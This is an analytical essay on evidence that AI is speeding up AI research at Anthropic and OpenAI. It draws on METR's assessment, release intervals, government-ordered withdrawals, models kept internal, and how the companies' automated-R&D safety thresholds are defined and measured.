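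From August to October 2026, a small METR team worked inside Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

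*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. This makes METR's finding of an acceleration more useful here than any count of releases, since money and chips are the obvious rival explanation.

If Anthropic always waited for the same amount of progress before a release, progress at 1.9 times the old rate would shorten a 100-day interval to 53 days. Without the 80% of the increase attributed to AI, the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one, and the interval would be 85 days. On METR's guess, AI would therefore explain 32 of the 47 days saved.

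The estimate is less certain than this arithmetic implies. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the scores, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR also found that AI could not yet, entirely by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

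Epoch AI's public scores allow a crude check. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by 12.7 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 20.5 points a year, 1.6 times as fast, to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the results support an acceleration but are weak evidence of its size.

Readers can't check METR's reasoning in detail. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's public statements had also been firmer than its private ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*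 (2026), the private version put the central estimate at just under a twofold speedup and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

These sources agree more on when AI's help increased than on how large it was. It was probably small for most of 2025, became substantial in the first months of 2026 and kept growing. Almost all of this evidence is about Anthropic, and nothing comparable exists for OpenAI.

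### What release counts can't show

In June 2026, Ethan Mollick noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were speeding up and other labs weren't. As an outside observer, he inferred from this that AI was helping to improve itself. SwiftAlerts' count confirmed the difference in speed.

The two companies also sold the most popular coding tools, so his explanation makes sense. But a company with a good coding model also has more customers and therefore more money. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The companies that sped up could have done so by hiring more people and running more projects at once, even if AI had written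 none of their code. They could also have decided to release smaller improvements.

OpenAI's record up to April 2026 fits this last possibility, since its releases came much faster after GPT-5 but its progress on the ECI hardly sped up. Anthropic's record fits Mollick's inference better, because its progress accelerated as well. The release counts look much the same for both companies.

The rest of the year is an awkward test for the inference. Both companies had by then added a tier of larger, more expensive models. These are the releases of the most capable model each one sold to the general public:

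| Company | Release | Date in 2026 | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | – |
| | Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
| | Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April | – |
| | GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 77 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 75 |

By 5 December neither company had released a successor. The average interval is 77 days for Anthropic and 69 for OpenAI, up from an average of 52 days for OpenAI between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If AI's share of the work alone set the pace, intervals should have shrunk in these months, when Anthropic's estimate of Claude's share rose towards 26%. The total number of launches stayed high because both companies released cheaper models in between, including Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July and the group released in September.

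Progress can still be fast when intervals lengthen, however, if each model improves more on the last. R&D World reports Anthropic's figures for a set of scientific research tasks, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, on which Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. The standard error was about four points, so the gain is real, although Anthropic chose which tests to publish and Fable 5.1 used a lot of tokens. A company whose research is speeding up can release models more often or improve each one more, so counting releases can miss the speedup.

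### Withdrawals, reviews and delays

Some of the longer gaps came from government intervention rather than research. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) covers the episode and reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) dates GPT-5.6's release to 9 July.

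A list of launch dates doesn't show Fable 5's withdrawal, because the model still counts as a June release. If its release is dated to the day customers got it back, the interval between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 grows from 12 days to 34, and the next one, to Fable 5.1, shrinks from 84 days to 62. Similarly, GPT-5.6's 77-day interval would be shorter if its release were dated to the day the first selected users got the model.

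An executive order in June had also called for a more regular process, a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement, but the actions against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 made the framework look less voluntary.

A review of fixed length should have little effect on release intervals in the long run. When projects overlap, it shifts every later launch by the same number of days, as a cut in testing does. Intervals stay longer only if the review delays later work or makes minor updates not worth the effort. An unpredictable review is worse for a company because it can't plan a launch without knowing when the review will end.

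A failed safety test can lengthen an interval more, because it sends the model back into training. This happened to GPT-6.1 Astra, which became GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI never gave an exact date for the originally planned October launch, but it would have come 28 to 58 days after GPT-6 Astra, so the delay added 17 to 47 days. This is the clearest case in 2026 of safety work lengthening an interval, and it involved one of the two companies that Mollick had singled out for their speed.

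### Models that stay inside the company

Suppose a company finishes model n on day cₙ and holds it for hₙ days before release. The public interval is then

(cₙ − cₙ₋₁) + (hₙ − hₙ₋₁).

The first bracket is the interval between finished models, and the second is the change in how long the company holds them. A company that finishes a model every 40 days and always holds it for 90 days has a public interval of 40 days, the same as if it released each model immediately. If it holds one model for 30 days, the next for 60 and the next for 90, the public interval is 70 days, although it still finishes a model every 40 days. If the holding time is constant but the company releases only every second model, the public interval is 80 days.

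Claude Mythos Preview is an example of this problem. Anthropic published its system card on 7 April 2026, 61 days after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and scored it 9 points above Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Most customers could not use Mythos Preview. They got Opus 4.7 nine days later and Opus 4.8 in May, which together added 2.7 points on Epoch AI's version in the 112 days after Opus 4.6. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but anyone following only the Opus models would have thought Anthropic was slowing down during the months of its largest jump. Fable 5 became publicly available 63 days after the Mythos Preview card was published.

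Anthropic continued to release some models in two forms. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out on the same day, are the same underlying model. Fable is public and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The capability gap between the two may be small outside those subjects.

Much less is known about OpenAI's unreleased models. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the company had posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of them on 6 October 2026. In papers dated 4 December, an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. OpenAI's release dates don't show when it finished these models or how many versions came between them.

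A few outsiders get to see such systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a spring study in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An outsider with that access could in principle measure the intervals between finished models, which the public can only guess at.

### The earlier pace as a yardstick

Developers use their own past speed to define when AI research automation becomes dangerous. OpenAI set such a threshold in April 2025, the month it released o3, in its Preparedness Framework, which lists the abilities it watches for. A model crosses the threshold if it causes a generational improvement, such as o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (OpenAI's example is four weeks), and sustains that pace for several months. Five times four weeks is 140 days, close to the 132 days between the releases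 of o1 and o3, so OpenAI seems to have based its example on the release dates rather than on the 99 days between the models' first published results.

To meet this definition, each model must be a generation better than the last, as well as launching four weeks after it. On the ECI, o3 scores 4.4 points higher than o1. Gaining that much every four weeks for three months would add about 14 points, as much as the best reasoning models have gained in a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came out 28 days after GPT-5.3-Codex but scored only 0.4 points higher.

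Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) show in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that Anthropic's threshold, double the normal rate of progress, can be equivalent to OpenAI's, though it sounds much lower. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of progress in one, which is twelve months more than the trend. OpenAI's three months at five times the normal rate gives fifteen months of progress, also twelve months more than the trend. OpenAI's threshold needs a more capable model because the same extra progress has to happen in a quarter of the time, so Anterola and colleagues propose it as a minimum that every company could accept.

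They measure the rate from a company's scores. If model n has score Cₙ and release date tₙ, its rate compared with an earlier model k places back is

r = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋ₖ) / (tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ),

and the company crosses the threshold when r is at least five times its earlier rate, r₀. The two models must be at least three months apart, because OpenAI's wording requires the speed-up to last. A company that releases a model every two months can never satisfy this with successive models, so the rule goes back through its earlier releases until it finds one old enough.

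For Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart in Anthropic's system card. They took the earlier rate from Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 122 and 138 and came out 357 days apart:

r₀ = (138 − 122) / 357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year.

Opus 4.6 was only 61 days older than Mythos Preview, so the comparison has to be with Opus 4.5, which was 134 days older:

r = (161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year.

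Dividing the second by the first gives 2.66, just over half of the threshold of 5. Without the three-month rule, a comparison with Opus 4.6 would give 3.29. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach the threshold.

The result depends heavily on the release date. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview and its scores secret until 9 June, when it released Fable 5, Opus 4.6 would have been old enough for the comparison, and the ratio would have been only 1.6, based on 9 points in 124 days. A company could therefore make the same model look much less alarming by waiting two months. Anterola and colleagues recognise this risk and would prefer to use the date when a model becomes available internally, though doing so may require outside auditors.

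Their rule also measures progress only after it has happened. Anthropic made the progress from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview before Mythos Preview could help with research, so any effect of that model would show up only in its successors. The ratio also includes progress from every cause, so if a company doubled its training compute, the resulting gains would count as much as gains from automating AI research. Anterola and colleagues accept this because faster progress brings other risks closer whatever causes it.

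Anthropic has since reworded its own threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in force from July 2026, which compares overall progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's more cautious *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past the company's early warning threshold, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Because the review covers the models Anthropic had on a given day, a delayed launch can't affect its findings.

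In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring progress by pretraining loss instead of release dates or test scores. Developers would publish their loss over time, adopt common limits on it, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic published its own loss curve in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss measures only the base model and is unaffected by reinforcement learning. A company that made R1 from V3, or GPT-5.1 from GPT-5's base model, would show no progress on this measure.
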